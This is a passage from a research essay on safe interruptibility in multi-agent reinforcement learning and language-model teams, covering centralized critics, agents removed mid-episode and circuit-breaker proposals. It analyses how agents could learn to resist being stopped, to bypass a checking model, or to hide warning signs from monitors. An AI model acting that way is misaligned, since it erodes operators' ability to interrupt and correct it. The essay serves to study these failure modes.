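A critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the agents won't have later. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) introduced MADDPG, which gives each agent a critic that takes the observations and actions of all the agents as input. MADDPG is a neural-network version of a joint-action learner, so the argument behind Theorem 2 applies to the rewards and next states that the critic learns from.

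The critic also needs a value for the next state, which MADDPG computes from the actions that slightly older copies of the agents' policies would choose, rather than the actions the agents take next. If those are copies of the base policies, the calculation doesn't use the operator's forced actions. The critic therefore avoids the bias from interrupted teammates, although interruptions can still affect it by changing how often the agents visit each state.

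This changes if the agents don't know each other's policies. Lowe and colleagues let each agent learn a model of the others from the actions it observes, which may include forced ones. If Bob's car had such a model of Adam's car, it would tailgate, as it did when it used a joint-action table and predictions.

Even with an accurate critic, the policy update can go wrong. To improve a's policy, MADDPG takes a's action from its current policy and the other agents' actions from the replay memory. MADDPG needs actions on a continuous scale, but the corresponding calculation for the matching game is simple. The critic correctly gives 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and b's stored action is 0 in 9.5% of steps. The advantage of 0 over 1 is therefore

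0.095 × (1 − 0) + 0.905 × (0 − 1) = −0.81

the same as without a shared critic.

In *FACMAC*, Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020) criticized this part of MADDPG for a different reason. The stored actions may differ greatly from what the other agents would do now, so an agent can settle on an action that suits only their old behaviour. FACMAC takes all the agents' actions from their current policies and improves those policies jointly. In a test with two agents, the reward rose along a narrow path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and leaving the path brought a small penalty. MADDPG got stuck within 200,000 steps, while a version with the new update reliably found the best policy.

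The same change would remove the bias from interruptions in the matching game. If b's action comes from its current base policy, the advantage is 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90, even if the memory is full of forced moves. Peng and colleagues didn't consider interruptions, and their joint update requires the agents to share a reward, which the two cars don't.

According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), MADDPG is no longer widely used, but many later methods have adopted its centralized critic. A designer who uses one of these methods and expects interruptions should check where its policy update gets the other agents' actions.

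### Agents removed in mid-episode

An operator may also remove an agent from the environment, for example by having someone carry a robot off the warehouse floor. The agent does not receive any reward its team earns afterwards. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) call this problem posthumous credit assignment in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*.

In one of their simulations, five agents have to escape from a dungeon, and all are rewarded if one gets out. The door needs a key, which appears only if an agent runs into a green dragon. The collision removes both the agent and the dragon. Agents trained separately with PPO escaped in roughly half of the episodes, when one of them hit the dragon by accident. Their reward fell during training, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the dragon. Each agent learned from what happened to it, and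 an agent that was removed never received a reward.

The usual remedy is an absorbing state, a placeholder that the agent occupies until the episode ends so that it still receives the team's later rewards. Cohen and colleagues argue that placeholders make learning harder for a network. In a simple test, networks had to compute the average of up to ten numbers, with a fixed value standing in for missing ones. An ordinary network needed more examples as the maximum number of placeholders increased. A network with attention, which processes only the numbers that are present, did better.

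The MA-POCA algorithm builds the same idea into a shared critic that takes input only from the agents still active. Over ten training runs per method, it clearly did better than PPO in the two tasks where agents came or went. It also learned much faster than COMA, an earlier shared-critic method that used placeholders for inactive agents, though COMA eventually found the best policy too.

The results are relevant to how agents would respond to being stopped, although no operator stops them in these tasks. Suppose five robots each deliver one crate per step, all five receive the team's total as their reward, and the operator removes one robot with ten steps to go. If that robot learns only from its own experience, it loses 10 × 5 = 50 in reward when removed. If it also gets credit for what the others deliver after its removal, it still receives 10 × 4 = 40 and loses only 10, so it has less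 reason to avoid the operator, though still some.

The other four robots also lose 10. The shared critic learns to assign lower values to situations that often lead to a removal, which gives the whole team an incentive to keep its members from being stopped. A designer could avoid this by ending the record at the removal and using the critic's estimate of what the full team would have earned from there. That estimate would need enough data from full teams in the same situations.

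COMA and MA-POCA don't correct for forced moves either. Both compare an agent's action with its alternatives while keeping its teammates' actual actions fixed. In the matching game, a would again learn to pick 1. This would not happen if a's policy update skipped the steps in which b was interrupted.

### Teams of language models

Language models now often work in teams, and developers can train them with the same policy-gradient methods. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) refers directly to safe interruptibility, but the interventions it studies offer suggestions instead of stopping the model. A second model comments on the group's reasoning, and the trained model chooses how to respond to each comment.

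The experiments used two group tasks. In one, the group chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule. In the other, it uses a balance to work out the weights of coloured blocks. The trained model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the model making suggestions was GPT-4o, which did not learn. Each task had 100 conversations of 15 turns each.

The Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR) method adds a penalty to PPO during training. The penalty grows with the difference between how likely the model's answer is under the normal instructions and how likely it is after the model is told that the suggestion cannot help. The model therefore learns to give answers it would also give if it had no reason to trust the suggestion.

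| Training method | Blocks: score | Cards: accuracy | Cards: new types of solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICR | 14.06 | 0.88 | 3.35 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 9.56 | 0.82 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 7.37 | 0.81 | 2.94 |
| Imitation of GPT-4o | 5.97 | 0.71 | −0.13 |

The score for the blocks combines how many statements the group agreed on with how many of those were correct. A medium penalty worked best. With a very small penalty, the model was worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and with a very large penalty, it gave too little weight to the task.

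Nath and Krishnaswamy call an agent safely interruptible if it accepts helpful suggestions and resists misleading ones. But an agent that evaluates a stop command before obeying it is not interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. The study also does not establish what the other agents in a team learn when an operator stops one of them.

The bias from the two cars could also arise here. Suppose one model writes code and can either submit it directly or hand it to a second model for checking. Tasks succeed 60% of the time when the code is submitted directly and 90% of the time when the second model checks it. If an operator stops the second model in half of the handovers, and those tasks count as failures, handing over succeeds only 45% of the time. The first model therefore learns to bypass the check.

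Deleting the interrupted tasks from the training data would restore the 90% only if the stops were unrelated to the quality of the code. If the operator stops the checker because it is about to run something dangerous, deletion removes the writer's worst work from the data. Pruning single steps is difficult because PPO for language models gives the reward only at the end of an answer, as Nath and Krishnaswamy describe.

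Other work on interrupting language models concerns single models. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) examines how models respond when someone interrupts them or changes the problem while they are working out an answer. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests six models on long web tasks in which the user adds to, revises or withdraws a request partway through, and calls research on such interruptions remarkably sparse. Neither paper examines what other agents learn from an interruption.

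No study seems to have tested dynamic safe interruptibility in a team of neural networks, with or without language models. The replay mechanism that El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed in 2017 also appears to be untested. A small first experiment could be to train the same team at several values of θ, remove the operator, and compare what the agents do.

### Guidance on stopping agents

Recent guidance for developers of AI agents focuses on ensuring that people can pause, redirect and shut down an agent, and undo its actions where possible. These measures protect the operator's ability to intervene, but they don't address what other agents learn from the interventions, as when Bob's car learned to follow too closely even though Adam's brakes worked.

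Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider large networks of agents that trade with one another and delegate tasks. They point out that stopping one agent isn't enough if it has already passed work on to others, so the system has to track every delegated task. They also call for a safe way to resume work after an unjustified stop. Their discussion of interruptibility doesn't address what the remaining agents learn from a stop.

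If those agents keep learning, some of the other proposals could work against interruptibility. Tomašev and colleagues suggest automatic circuit breakers that respond to signs of trouble, for example by raising an agent's transaction costs or limiting how often it can act. An agent that learns from its earnings would have a reason to avoid triggering the breaker, either by behaving better or by hiding the warning signs. They also recommend hiding the details of the monitoring system from the agents so that they can't exploit it. This makes deliberate evasion harder, but an agent might still learn to avoid the breaker without knowing how the monitoring works, just as Bob's car learned to keep Adam from braking without knowing anything about him.

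Many deployed language models don't update their weights while they work, so interrupting them doesn't change their weights at the time. The problem arises when developers train the next version on records of that work. To prune or reweight those records, developers need to know which agents were interrupted, at which step, and whether the operator was reacting to something the agents had done.
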